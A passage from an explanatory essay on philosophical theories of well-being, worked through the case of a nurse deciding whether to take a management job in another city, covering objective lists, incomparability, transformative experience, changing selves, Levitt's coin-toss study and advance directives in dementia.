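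Objective list theorists can use perfectionism to explain why the items on their list are good for people. Perfectionists such as Thomas Hurka say that these items are good for us because they perfect human nature. If acquiring knowledge is part of human nature, knowledge is good for us. Aristotle argued similarly that the characteristic activity of human beings is to exercise reason, so our good lies in exercising it well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems to confuse being a good example of a human being with having a life that is good for you. Perfectionists also have difficulty explaining why simple pleasures are good for us. A hot bath seems good for a tired nurse, but it is hard to name the human capacity it perfects.

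Other philosophers explain the list by appealing to basic needs, and some offer no explanation. Fletcher defends a bare list against the charge that it is arbitrary. He says that all explanation stops somewhere, and that a hedonist can't say much about why pleasure is good either. This is a fair reply, but an adviser with a bare list has less to say when someone disagrees with her. If Mara thinks gardening belongs on the list, a perfectionist can ask which human capacities it develops. An adviser without an explanation can only compare her own judgements about particular cases with Mara's.

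### What a contented person may be missing

An adviser who uses an objective list of goods can tell someone who is content and well informed that her life still lacks something. *The Elements of Well-Being* describes a life that lacks friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy, and so could be of low quality even though it is full of pleasure and fulfilled desires for other things. The gifted nurse who prefers jigsaw puzzles is a milder case. Even if she has missed no relevant fact and would enjoy nothing else more, an objective list theorist can say she is missing out on achievement.

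Advisers who reject the theory may still find a list useful as a reminder. Some laws contain similar checklists for people who must decide for others. If Mara has talked for an hour about salary and authority, her adviser can check the list and ask what she will do for fun in a city where she knows nobody.

Even if Mara's life lacks one of the goods on the list, adding it might not make her life better, because she usually has to give up another to get it.

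### Mara's two lives, scored

Suppose the adviser picks four goods and scores both of Mara's options on each, from 0 to 10.

| Good | Moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 8 | 5 |
| Relationships | 4 | 9 |
| Enjoyment | 6 | 6 |
| Security | 8 | 5 |

She then gives each good a weight, so that the weights add up to 1, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. If achievement has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, she gets:

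- Moving: 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.8
- Staying: 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.0

Now suppose she gives relationships the 0.4 and achievement 0.2:

- Moving: 0.2 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.0
- Staying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.8

The result is exactly reversed, though nothing about the job, the city or Mara has changed. If achievement and relationships each have a weight of 0.3, both lives score 6.4. As long as the weights for enjoyment and security stay the same, the recommendation depends entirely on whether achievement counts for more than relationships, which is roughly what Mara wanted to know.

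A weight of 0.4 for relationships means nothing until someone defines how much friendship is worth one point. Adding the scores also assumes that a high score on one good can always make up for a low score on another. Fletcher, who gives no weights for his own list, points out that some goods might be necessary for a good life, however much a person has of the rest. If a good life requires a relationships score of at least 5, Mara should not move, whatever the totals are.

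An informed-desire theorist could use the weights Mara would choose if she were fully informed. An objective list theorist can't treat those weights as final, because on an objective list theory even a fully informed Mara could value friendship too little. The theorist's own judgement is the only other obvious source of weights.

It may be easier to improve an option than to decide which weights are right. If the new hospital let Mara work four long days a week and spend most weekends at home, moving might score 7 for relationships. It would then score higher overall on both sets of weights, by 7.4 to 6.0 on the first and 7.2 to 6.8 on the second. The adviser could recommend moving without deciding which set was right.

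### Why there may be no correct weights

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were equal, a slightly better legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it might not be. Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

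Mara can try the same test. Suppose she thinks neither of her options is better, and the hospital then offers her an extra week's holiday. Moving with the extra week is better than moving without it. If Mara still doesn't think it's better than staying, the original options were not equally good. A weighted sum can't represent this. With the weights that gave both lives a total of 6.4, raising the new job's security score from 8 to 8.1 increases its total to 6.42, so moving ranks above staying. If Raz is right about cases like Mara's, every set of weights gives a more definite answer than there is.

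Ruth Chang calls this reasoning the Small Improvement Argument. She accepts that sometimes neither option is better and the two aren't equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) argues that, besides being better, worse or equal, one thing may compare with another in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Her best-known example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains her argument that the two are comparable. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small difference between neighbours in the series can't make a comparison with Mozart impossible, so Michelangelo must be comparable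 with him too.

Arguments that proceed by small steps often go wrong. For example, losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but losing enough hairs does. Chang recognises that her argument resembles this one, but argues that the resemblance is misleading. Others, including the philosopher John Broome, think vagueness is the whole explanation. "Better than" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does, and Mara's choice may be one of them.

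Mara may also not know which option is better. If she is very unsure about both lives, a week's holiday won't be enough to decide her choice, even if one life is much better for her. Chang (2017) replies in *Hard Choices* with the example of choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet. Someone who has just tasted both knows whether she finds either one tastier. If she finds neither tastier, and still doesn't after adding whipped cream to the pie, the two were not equally tasty, and she wasn't missing any information. This seems right about dessert, and it shows that ignorance does not explain every hard choice. But Mara can't try both lives before choosing, and Chang accepts that people facing hard choices are usually ignorant of something.

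The lack of a common unit doesn't make comparison impossible either. As Chang says, no unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement plainly contributes more to a person's well-being. An adviser can be confident that a slightly larger office would not make up for Mara losing all her friends.

If Mara's difficulty is incomparability, parity or vagueness rather than ignorance, she can stop looking for information once she knows what the two lives would be like. Raz thought she could then rationally choose either. Chang disagrees about incomparable options, which she thinks nobody can rationally choose between. But if two options are on a par, she thinks a person can commit to one and so give herself a reason to stick with it.

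Sticking with a choice matters because a series of choices can do harm even if each is reasonable. Mara might take the management post, leave it for a nursing job slightly worse than her old one, and then leave that for a management post slightly worse than the first. If she found each pair hard to compare, no single move would be a mistake, but she would end up worse off than if she had kept the first post. One reply is that careers usually go well only for people who stay in them for a while, so the reasons for choosing either career are also reasons not to keep switching.

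Raz thought that refusing to compare certain goods is part of a good life. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their husband or wife for a month. Raz thought that a person who treats companionship and money as comparable is incapable of companionship. Mara might react the same way if an economist asked what salary would make up for leaving her friends. But Raz did not think companionship was worth more than money, or that it was irrational to choose the money, so her indignation would not show that she ought to stay.

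### Elitism, resonance and hybrid theories

Mara may object that a stranger with a list of goods has no standing to tell her what is good for her. Philosophers call this the charge of elitism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers one possible answer, that a theory can be elitist and still be true. But this answer does not satisfy Railton's resonance requirement, that what is good for a person must be able to engage her.

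Fletcher argues that his list largely meets Railton's concern because each of its six goods involves a favourable attitude. A friend has to feel affection, and an achiever has to have aimed at what she achieves. If Mara has much of what is on this list, she can't be indifferent to her whole life. On a list of social roles, someone who hated her role would still be doing well.

One of Fletcher's own examples shows that this doesn't satisfy the requirement in its strict form. An ascetic avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. If he feels some anyway, it is good for him on Fletcher's view, although he wishes he didn't have it. The nurse with the jigsaws could make a similar complaint. She would have to care about an achievement in order to have it, but Fletcher can still say that her life would be better with it even though she doesn't care now.

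Hybrid theorists hold that something benefits a person only if it is worthwhile and she also wants or enjoys it. Clark names Robert Adams, Shelly Kagan and Susan Wolf as defenders of this view. A hybrid theorist would recommend a promotion to the nurse only if she might come to care about the work. That seems sensible, and it would stop advisers from pushing people into worthy lives that they hate.

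But the hybrid theorist must then deny that some real enjoyment is good for people. If counting grass is worthless, someone who happily counts it gets no benefit from the enjoyment, which is hard to believe. Harm raises another problem. If a bad thing harmed people only when they minded it, malnutrition would not have harmed the women in Andhra Pradesh who thought nothing was wrong with their health. A hybrid theorist can avoid this by saying that bad things can harm people who don't mind them, but she then has to explain why good things benefit people only if they care about them.

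### Why a list does not license interference

Knowing what is good for Mara does not give anyone the right to impose it on her, whichever theory is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mill, on some readings, came close to combining a highly elitist view of well-being with a strict ban on paternalism. People sometimes worry that an adviser with an objective list will start giving orders, but an adviser with a subjective theory might do the same. A hedonist who was sure that Mara had misjudged her future feelings might be just as eager to overrule her.

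Some lists contain reasons against interfering. Griffin's list includes autonomy, so an adviser who made the decision for Mara would deprive her of one good to give her another. Enough of the other good might still outweigh the loss. But if friendship and achievement partly consist of a person's own attitudes, nobody can supply them by force. An adviser who secretly turned down the job for Mara would keep her near her friends, but she might resent her evenings with them.

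### The three theories compared

The table compares hedonism and objective list theory with the informed version of desire theory. The last two rows give cases in which the advice differs.

| | Hedonism | Informed-desire theory | Objective list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as evidence? | How Mara feels, and how people in similar jobs feel | What she wants, and whether she still wants it once she knows more | What each life would contain, such as friends, health and chances to use her abilities |
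| Can she be mistaken about her own good? | Yes, about how strong her feelings will be and how long they will last | Yes, about what she would want if informed | Yes, even if she is informed and content |
| What must the adviser know? | The strength and duration of each feeling | Her informed desires and how strong they are | Which goods belong on the list and how much each counts |
| New colleagues would only pretend to like her | No loss if she never finds out | A loss, because she wants them to like her | A loss, because pretence is not friendship |
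| A gifted nurse prefers jigsaws | Leave her to them, unless she would enjoy something else more | Leave her to them, if she knows what she is missing | Suggest something more demanding |

### Can an adviser avoid choosing a theory?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has tried to use people's preferences without treating them as what well-being consists in. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he argues that choices can be evidence of what is good for people, as doctors treat a temperature as evidence of an infection. Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, sets out the conditions:

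1. The person has true beliefs about the available options.
2. She is a competent judge of what is good for her.
3. Her choice aims at her own well-being.

Mara's choice fails the first condition if she expects to visit her father every other weekend but the rota allows only one visit every six weeks. It fails the third if she turns the post down purely for his sake. Her adviser can check both conditions without a theory of well-being. The second condition is harder to check, because it is difficult to tell who is a good judge of well-being without some idea of what well-being is. For this, Hausman relies on platitudes that nearly everyone accepts.

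Hersch objects that platitudes can support other kinds of evidence just as well. Happiness surveys, for example, are good evidence under suitable conditions, but they sometimes conflict with people's choices, and Hausman then has no way to decide between them. This is a serious difficulty for a government, which has to act on one measure or the other, but Mara's adviser can report the conflict. "You want this job, and four of the five people I spoke to hated it" is useful to Mara even if neither she nor her adviser knows which fact matters more.

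Valerie Tiberius offers a theory that an adviser can apply without first deciding what is worth valuing. In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), which is largely about how friends can help each other, she argues that people's lives go well to the extent that they fulfil, over time, values that suit them and fit together. Mara might value being a good daughter and being good at her work. Her adviser can ask what each would involve before trying to weigh one against the other. Mara might manage to be a good daughter from 500 km away if that means arranging her father's care and ringing him every evening, but not if it means eating with him on Sundays.

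Tiberius has also argued, with Haybron, that governments should be guided by what people value for their own welfare, because nobody has better access to what is good for them than they do. Hersch replies that where all the main theories agree, any of them would lead to the same advice, and where they disagree, we can't tell whether people's values are roughly right without a standard to judge them by. An adviser needs a standard less than a government does, since she can follow Mara's values because the life is Mara's, even if she suspects some of them are mistaken.

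Taylor looks instead for things that every mainstream theory treats as relevant. He calls something a marker of well-being if, on each of these theories, it is part of well-being, reliably produces it or reliably indicates it. Health, for example, is part of well-being on many objective lists. A hedonist thinks it usually makes people happier, and a desire theorist thinks it helps them get what they want. Taylor provisionally proposes nine markers:

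- happiness
- health
- satisfaction with one's life
- success in one's central goals
- supportive relationships
- personal development
- leisure
- adequate income
- rewarding employment

The list would help Mara's adviser plan a conversation. Taylor lists only *adequate* income, because extra income seems to affect most other markers much more when people are poor. If Mara already earns enough to stay healthy and pursue her goals, a 40% raise is weaker evidence of what is good for her than it first seems. Taylor gives no figure for adequate income, since it varies between people and societies.

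An adviser can go wrong by trying to produce markers of well-being directly. Taylor imagines a case in which happy people smile more but smiling has no effect on well-being. In that case, a drug that made people smile would do them no good. Taylor also did not design his markers to settle choices between them. The post would probably give Mara more personal development but fewer supportive relationships, so an adviser would still have to weigh one against the other.

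Hersch's own compromise, which he offers for public policy, takes one condition from each family of theories. It counts an experience (for the hedonist) that the person endorses (for the desire theorist) of something that actually happens (for the objective list theorist). He compares this to choosing a televised sport for three friends who like, respectively, ball games, games without physical contact and team sports. They can all watch volleyball. Time with Mara's real friends meets all three conditions, but time with colleagues who only pretended to like her would fail the third. The compromise also excludes anything that fails even one condition. If a researcher's work leads to a cure after she has lost touch with the field, and she never hears of it, the compromise implies that the cure adds nothing to her well-being. Hersch accepts this, but many objective list theorists would not.

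Anna Alexandrova questions whether people usually need a standard for well-being as a whole. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), she argues that what we mean by "doing well" depends on the context. If Mara faints on the ward and a colleague asks how she is, "fine" can be the right answer once her blood pressure is back to normal, even if she is miserable about her father. A close friend who asks the same question over dinner wants to know much more.

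Alexandrova does not recommend doing without theory. *Wellbeing public policy needs more theory* (Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2024) argues that the evidence behind well-being policy is deficient because it lacks theory. Her view would suit many advisers well. A physiotherapist, for example, needs to know what counts as doing well with a bad back, but can leave the rest of the patient's life to others.

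Hersch replies that somebody eventually has to compare the different areas. A health minister may be able to think only about health, but a prime minister who divides money between health, education and defence needs to know how each affects people's lives overall. Mara is more like the prime minister, because she has to divide her years between work, friends and family. A careers adviser could tell her how good the post is as a job, but that would answer only part of her question.

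### Doubts about overall well-being

Scanlon thinks we seldom need the idea of overall well-being. Someone listening to a singer might say they enjoy the music, but it would be odd to add that the enjoyment contributes to their well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this is odd only because everyone already knows it. It would be worth saying to an ascetic who thought enjoyment worthless. People also ask whether an ambitious project would be good for them overall, especially if it means years of discomfort.

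Scanlon has a more interesting argument about compensation. If overall well-being existed, losing one good for a greater gain elsewhere in one's life should feel like a good exchange. But he says giving up comfort now for later health feels like a sacrifice. The encyclopedia's author reports a different experience. Giving blood feels to him like a small sacrifice, but going to the dentist feels like weighing pain now against pain later.

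Feelings of sacrifice are poor evidence for either side, because people can regret a loss without doubting that they chose well. Griffin pointed out that what we gain often can't replace what we lose, even when we can compare the two. Someone who much prefers vanilla ice cream may choose two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate and still be a little sorry to miss the chocolate. Mara might miss her friends every week and still be right that the move was better for her.

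Steven Cahn rejects the question of which achievement would be best for a person. In *Maximizing Well-Being?*, on the Blog of the APA, he describes two characters from *Happiness and Goodness*, his book with Christine Vitrano. Pat is an eminent philosophy professor with a happy marriage and two children, who plays bridge and the cello. Lee never went to college, inherited a fortune, and spends it on surfing, travel, fine houses and good causes. Both are healthy, kind and satisfied with their lives. Cahn asks whether it would be best for Pat to lead a philosophers' association, reach a high rank in bridge or play a concerto with the Boston Symphony Orchestra. He says he doesn't understand the question and suspects that Pat wouldn't either.

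Cahn reasonably asks why lists of objective goods should count knowledge for more than wealth, or awareness of beauty for more than awareness of the variety of animals. He notes that philosophers naturally find philosophy worthwhile. So an adviser should be suspicious of any list on which her own life does unusually well.

But Cahn's two lives both contain friends, health, enjoyment and virtue, which make up much of the usual lists of goods. Cahn also comes close to a view about what makes a life go well when he says the key point is that both people are happy. He thinks Pat might not know which success would turn out best because any of them could go wrong. Pat might, for example, lose badly at bridge or forget the music on stage. That is a problem of foresight, and it arises only if some outcomes would be better for Pat than others. If the concert and the bridge tournament fell on the same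 weekend, Pat could ask a friend which to choose, and the friend would understand the question.

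## When the choice changes the person

So far Mara's adviser has compared her two lives by a fixed standard, whether that was her feelings, her informed desires or a weighted list of goods. But a new job can change what a person cares about. After three years as a manager, Mara might take more pride in a well-run department than she ever took in nursing, and miss her old evenings less than she now expects. She would then judge the move by values she acquired because she moved.

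In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) compared rational choice theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or at the scale of outer space. She thought the theory suited middle-sized decisions and might fail for very small and very big ones. A decision is big in her sense if it changes a person's core beliefs and desires, if she can't undo it, if she makes it knowingly, and if she keeps thinking about the life she turned down. People can also drift into such a change. Mara might cover for an absent manager one month and take over the rota the next, without ever deciding to become a manager.

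Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. Eventually he had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He had not wanted a boring parent's preferences beforehand, but he seemed glad to have them afterwards. She asked how anyone could say whether he had chosen rightly, and whether they would be answering for the man he was before or the man he became.

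The philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It is epistemically transformative if they can learn what it is like only by having it. It is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be them, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. A transformative choice leads to an experience that is both, so the person cannot imagine the outcome beforehand or rely on their current values to judge it.

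### Becoming a parent

Paul's main example is having a first child. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, describes someone who has the health and money to become a parent and decides in the way that guides for prospective parents recommend, by reflecting on what it would be like. Paul argues that nobody can choose rationally like this:

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough value for each outcome.
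2. This person values the outcomes by what they would be like for her.
3. Having a first child is unlike any earlier experience, so she can't know beforehand what it would be like.
4. She therefore can't give that outcome even a rough value.
5. So it isn't rational for her to have a child on this basis, or to remain childless on this basis.

Paul supports the third step with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A scientist has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Paul adds that, before leaving, she couldn't have known whether seeing red would delight or terrify her, so she couldn't have put a value on the experience.

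A cautious rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, doesn't help someone decide whether to become a parent. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can follow the rule and order the steak, because she has eaten both decent steak and chewy seafood and knows how bad a poor meal would be. A prospective parent has no comparable experience from which to judge how bad the worst outcome would be.

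Paul's argument applies to people who decide whether to have children based on what they expect parenthood to feel like, which is how most people now decide. It doesn't apply to a farmer who had children because he needed help on the farm. Paul takes no position on whether people should have children.

### Asking people who already know

The speed daters in Gilbert's experiment predicted their enjoyment better from a stranger's rating than from a profile, so a person wondering about parenthood might do better to ask parents than to imagine it. The statistician Andrew Gelman has long held that people can choose rationally whether to try to have a child, a view he repeated in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025).

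In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew reformulates decision theory so that a person can treat the value of a new experience as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose that, judging by what similar people report, Sally has a 70% chance of valuing parenthood at 10 and a 30% chance of valuing it at −4. Parenthood's expected value for her is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8. If remaining childless is worth 5 to her, she should have a child, and she can work this out without knowing what parenthood is like.

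Paul replies that people can't learn what an experience is like from testimony, any more than they can learn the taste of Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, from a description. Paul also argues that looking after a niece is too different from having one's own child to show what that would be like. In *What you can't expect when you're expecting*, Paul and Healy (2013) argue that a person who has never had a child doesn't know herself well enough to tell which parents she resembles.

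Following the statistics could also lead to strange decisions. When Paul wrote, many studies suggested that parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with their lives than other people, though the results were mixed. Someone who followed those averages would remain childless even if she had always longed for a child. If the averages were reversed, someone who followed them would become a mother even if she had always expected to be miserable as one.

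The point about Vegemite is true, but it leaves open whether testimony can tell a person how much she would value an experience. Paul allows that Sally could use decision theory if a perfect physical duplicate of her had a child and then told her what values to assign. Paul dismisses this case as science fiction, but it shows that someone can learn the value of an experience without learning what it is like, if her informant resembles her closely enough. Real parents resemble Sally only to some extent, so their reports give her some evidence, though weaker evidence than a duplicate's would.

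Sally could also take her own feelings into account by asking whether parents who had longed for a child were more glad afterwards than parents who hadn't. Paul replies that researchers don't yet know which characteristics matter, which is a good reason to distrust precise numbers like 70%. Paul also worries that people who relied on others' reports would not be choosing authentically, because they would be setting aside their own view of their future. An adviser can partly address this worry by giving Sally the evidence and letting her decide what to do with it.

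In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul suggests that a person can choose based on whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. This might suit someone curious. But a person can learn as much from a miserable life as from a happy one, and most people who ask for advice want to know which they would get.

Another weakness of testimony is that the choice may have changed the tastes of the person giving it. Paul (2019) discusses a case in which a friend has become a vampire and explains that nobody can know what it is like without becoming one. If the friend recommends it, she does so with a vampire's tastes. Her enthusiasm is good evidence that a new vampire would be content, but it doesn't show whether a human being has reason to become one.

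Mara can already imagine much of a manager's life, but she would find it harder to foresee how the job might change her values.

### How much people expect to change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds reported, since both groups were describing the years from 30 to 40. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported.

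In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked 170 people what they would pay for concert tickets. On average, people would pay $129 to see their current favourite musician in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite musician from ten years earlier in the week of the experiment.

These comparisons are between different people, and the older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. The researchers checked this against a survey that measured the personalities of more than 3,800 Americans twice, about a decade apart. The changes people remembered were about as large as those the survey measured. This check covered personality but not values or tastes.

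If Mara says that she will always be a bedside nurse at heart, her adviser should expect her to change somewhat more than she predicts. The study doesn't show which way she would change, but Pettigrew notes that people often take on values that suit their jobs and the people around them. He cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values move towards those of their new country. So Mara would probably come to care more about what managers care about.

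### Weighing two Maras

Pettigrew struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected parenthood to change his values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) invents a case much like Mara's. Aneri can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values, or train for the police. She would find police work frustrating if her values stayed the same. But the work would probably change them, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now.

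Pettigrew's other cases suggest that it is wrong to consult only a person's present values, or only the values she will have when she lives with the result. Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love it today but probably won't at ninety, so his present values are a poor guide. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. A child conceived three months later would face no such risk. If she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child and be glad that she did not wait, but that is hardly a good reason not to wait.

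Pettigrew therefore proposes a compromise. Mara should think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves, with her present self deciding for the group. In the published version of the book, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew says she should rely on her present beliefs about what will happen, but value each outcome by a weighted average of its worth to her different selves.

Suppose Mara's present and future selves value her options like this, and leave her past selves aside for now:

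| | Value to Mara now | Value to Mara afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 5 | 9 |
| Staying | 7 | 7 |

The 9 and the lower 7 belong to two different future Maras, only one of whom will ever exist. If *w* is the weight of her present self and 1 − *w* the weight of her future self, then:

- Moving is worth 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*.
- Staying is worth 7*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7.

Moving is better if 9 − 4*w* is greater than 7, which is true when Mara's present self gets less than half the weight. For example, moving scores 7.8 at a weight of 0.3 but only 6.2 at a weight of 0.7.

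This assumes that her values will certainly change. If there is only a 60% chance that she comes to value moving at 9, and otherwise she still values it at 5, the average value of moving to her future self is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4. Moving is then better only if her present self gets less than about 17% of the weight. So an adviser who accepts Pettigrew's method still has to estimate how likely Mara is to change, and the recommendation can depend on that estimate as much as on the weights.

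### What could set the weight

One simple method is to count every year equally. If Mara's present values would last one more year and her new ones the following twenty, they would get less than 5% of the weight. This method implies that a person should nearly always choose whatever she will adapt to best, even if the idea appals her now.

Another approach is to weight a future self by how closely she resembles the present one. Parfit thought that a person could reasonably care less about her distant future if her psychological connections to her future self, such as shared memories and intentions, would be weak. This would protect Mara's present values from being overridden by those of a very different future self. But it means that the more a choice would change her, the less its effects on the changed person would count. A drug that altered someone's character and left her in pain for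 years would then seem less bad because it altered her character so much, which can't be right.

In a blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew appeals to something like a moral duty between selves. On his view, Mara's present self would have to give some weight to her future selves, because her decision affects them, though she may favour her own values a little. She may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her. If Mara gave up her twenties to train as a nurse, perhaps her younger self's love of nursing should count. But people also need to be able to drop old ambitions, and her younger self made those sacrifices without asking for anything in return. Pettigrew accepts that these duties don't determine exactly how much weight each self should get.

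How a value would change also seems relevant. Mara may come to value management because she sees a well-planned rota prevent mistakes that used to harm patients. Her later view would rest on something she doesn't yet appreciate, and an informed-desire theorist would give that view extra weight. Or she may come to value the job because she gave up so much for it and can't bear to think it was a mistake. An adviser could ask current managers what changed their minds. When they can name something they learned, their new values are better evidence of what Mara is missing.

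### Can the selves share a scale?

Mara's 5 and her future self's 9 can be added together only if both selves use the scale in the same way. Suppose managers in her hospital describe everything in stronger terms, so the future Mara would say 9 where Mara now would say 6. Moving then scores 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − *w*, which is below 7 whatever the weight.

Pettigrew's book discusses several ways to match the scales. On the zero-one rule, each self gives 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. But this gives someone who has become calmer about everything the same range as someone who cares passionately, so the rule misses a real difference between them. He also considers using outcomes that both selves value equally as fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. For Mara these might be a week of flu and a visit from her father. A former nurse who says that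 running a good department means more to her than several such visits, and that nursing never did, gives Mara more useful information than one who answers with a 9.

The method fails if a new life also changes the value of the fixed points. Mara might appreciate her father's visits much more if they became rare. For the choice between two hospital jobs, though, an adviser can probably find enough things whose value would stay roughly the same.

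### Letting a coin decide

People who make a big change usually differ in other ways from people who don't, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to learn whether change does people good. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) describes how he got round this problem by persuading people to let a coin decide. In January 2013 he launched a website for people who were struggling with a decision. They chose a question such as "Should I quit my job?" and rated their current happiness, and then the site tossed a virtual coin, with heads usually meaning change. Two and six months later, Levitt asked them what they had done and how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 10. He had 22,511 usable tosses.

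Many people did what the coin indicated. Those who got heads were about 25 percentage points more likely to report a change than those who got tails. The effect was about a third as large on important questions, where about 56% of people followed the coin, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Because the coin was random, Levitt could estimate the effect of changing by dividing the difference in average happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in the share who changed. For example, if heads raised average happiness by 0.1 points and the share who changed by 10 percentage points, the estimate would be one point for each person who changed because of the coin. In an earlier version of the paper, Levitt (2016) found no clear effect after two months. After six months, people who had made an important change because of the coin were happier by about one standard deviation,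 a large effect. The estimates were especially large for quitting a job and ending a relationship.

*Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020) reports Levitt's rule of thumb that anyone who can't decide should choose the change. His evidence is too narrow to support such a general rule. Most participants heard about the coin-toss site through his own podcast, blog and similar media. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and they were willing to toss a coin over a job or a marriage. He received 13,935 completed surveys after two months but only 8,159 after six. Participants also reported their own happiness and behaviour, and knew that he hoped they would follow the coin. Friends or relatives checked some answers, but only about 30% of participants had named someone who could do so.

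The study provides some support for Mara leaving her present job if she is torn. It provides almost none for moving 500 km, because the coin had no effect on whether people who asked "Should I move?" did so. It also provides little evidence about the most transformative choices. Only 415 people tossed a coin about having a child and 42 about adopting one, and six months is too short to discover what kind of parent one has become.

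### The order of good and bad years

Averaging the values of different selves leaves out the order in which they live. The philosopher J. David Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that a life that improves can be better than one that declines, even if both contain the same amount of momentary well-being.

Velleman thought the value of a life depends on how its events are related, and not simply on giving later years more weight. A woman might spend ten years in a troubled marriage, divorce, and then find happiness with someone else. Or she might find equal happiness with her first husband because of what the two of them learned from those ten years. Only in the second life do the bad years contribute to the later happiness. If Velleman is right, two hard years as a manager would be less bad for Mara if they taught her to run a good department than if she quit and later had some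 unrelated good luck.

A hedonist can answer that people who learn from their troubles usually feel better about them, and that this pleasure counts towards their well-being. Velleman's cases are supposed to hold such feelings constant, but it is hard to be sure that readers do so when they imagine them. An adviser would also find his conclusion difficult to use, because nobody can know when Mara accepts the post whether two bad years will be a lesson or a waste.

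Velleman thought that how well a person's life goes as a whole cannot be calculated from how well she is doing at each moment, or vice versa. He held that someone might rationally be willing to die with a few good weeks ahead of her because of how she wanted her life to end. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin applied a similar idea to dementia.

### A contented patient and her earlier wishes

In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins (2014) describes a woman, Rupina, who wrote an advance directive, a statement of her wishes for future medical care. In it, she asked that nobody treat her for any life-threatening condition if she ever developed Alzheimer's disease. She knew that some patients with the disease are content, but she disliked the thought of her life ending in dementia. She now has Alzheimer's, enjoys most of her days and is afraid of dying. Then she catches pneumonia, which antibiotics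 would probably cure. Hawkins asks what would be best for her.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin distinguished people's experiential interests in pleasant experiences from their critical interests, which reflect their judgements about what makes a life good. He thought critical interests matter more, and that satisfying one can benefit a person who no longer knows she had it. On this view, Rupina's fear of dying has some weight, but it would be best for her if her doctors let her die.

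The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected to Dworkin's argument in 1995. She doubted that most people care as much as he supposed about whether their lives form a coherent story. She also pointed out that people write directives without knowing what dementia will be like for them, and can't reconsider once they have it. The second objection resembles Paul's argument about parenthood, except that a new parent can revise her opinion and act on it.

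Dresser raised a more radical doubt in 1986. Some philosophers think the patient may not be the same person as the woman who signed the directive. If so, the signer's wishes would be no better a guide to the patient's good than a stranger's. But the patient would then also have no claim to the signer's savings, which few people would accept. Hawkins assumes that Rupina is one person throughout.

Agnieszka Jaworska questions Dworkin's belief that patients like Rupina have only experiential interests. She argues that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's still value things, meaning that they care about more than having pleasant experiences. Rupina might, for instance, think it important to be kind to her visitors. Hawkins finds this persuasive but notes that it only replaces one conflict with another, because someone could still argue that Rupina's earlier critical interests should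 take priority over her current ones.

Hawkins denies that this conflict exists, because she thinks desires a person no longer has never determine what is good for her. A competent adult's considered wishes deserve respect, but people sometimes get exactly what they wanted and find that they are no better off in their own judgment. Hawkins also rejects the idea that an act benefits a person just because it improves her life considered as a whole. Dying now might make Rupina's life fit her ideals better, but Hawkins thinks this alone does not give someone who wants to do her good a reason to withhold the antibiotics. She concludes that treatment is best for Rupina, though she stresses that many other patients are often anxious or afraid.

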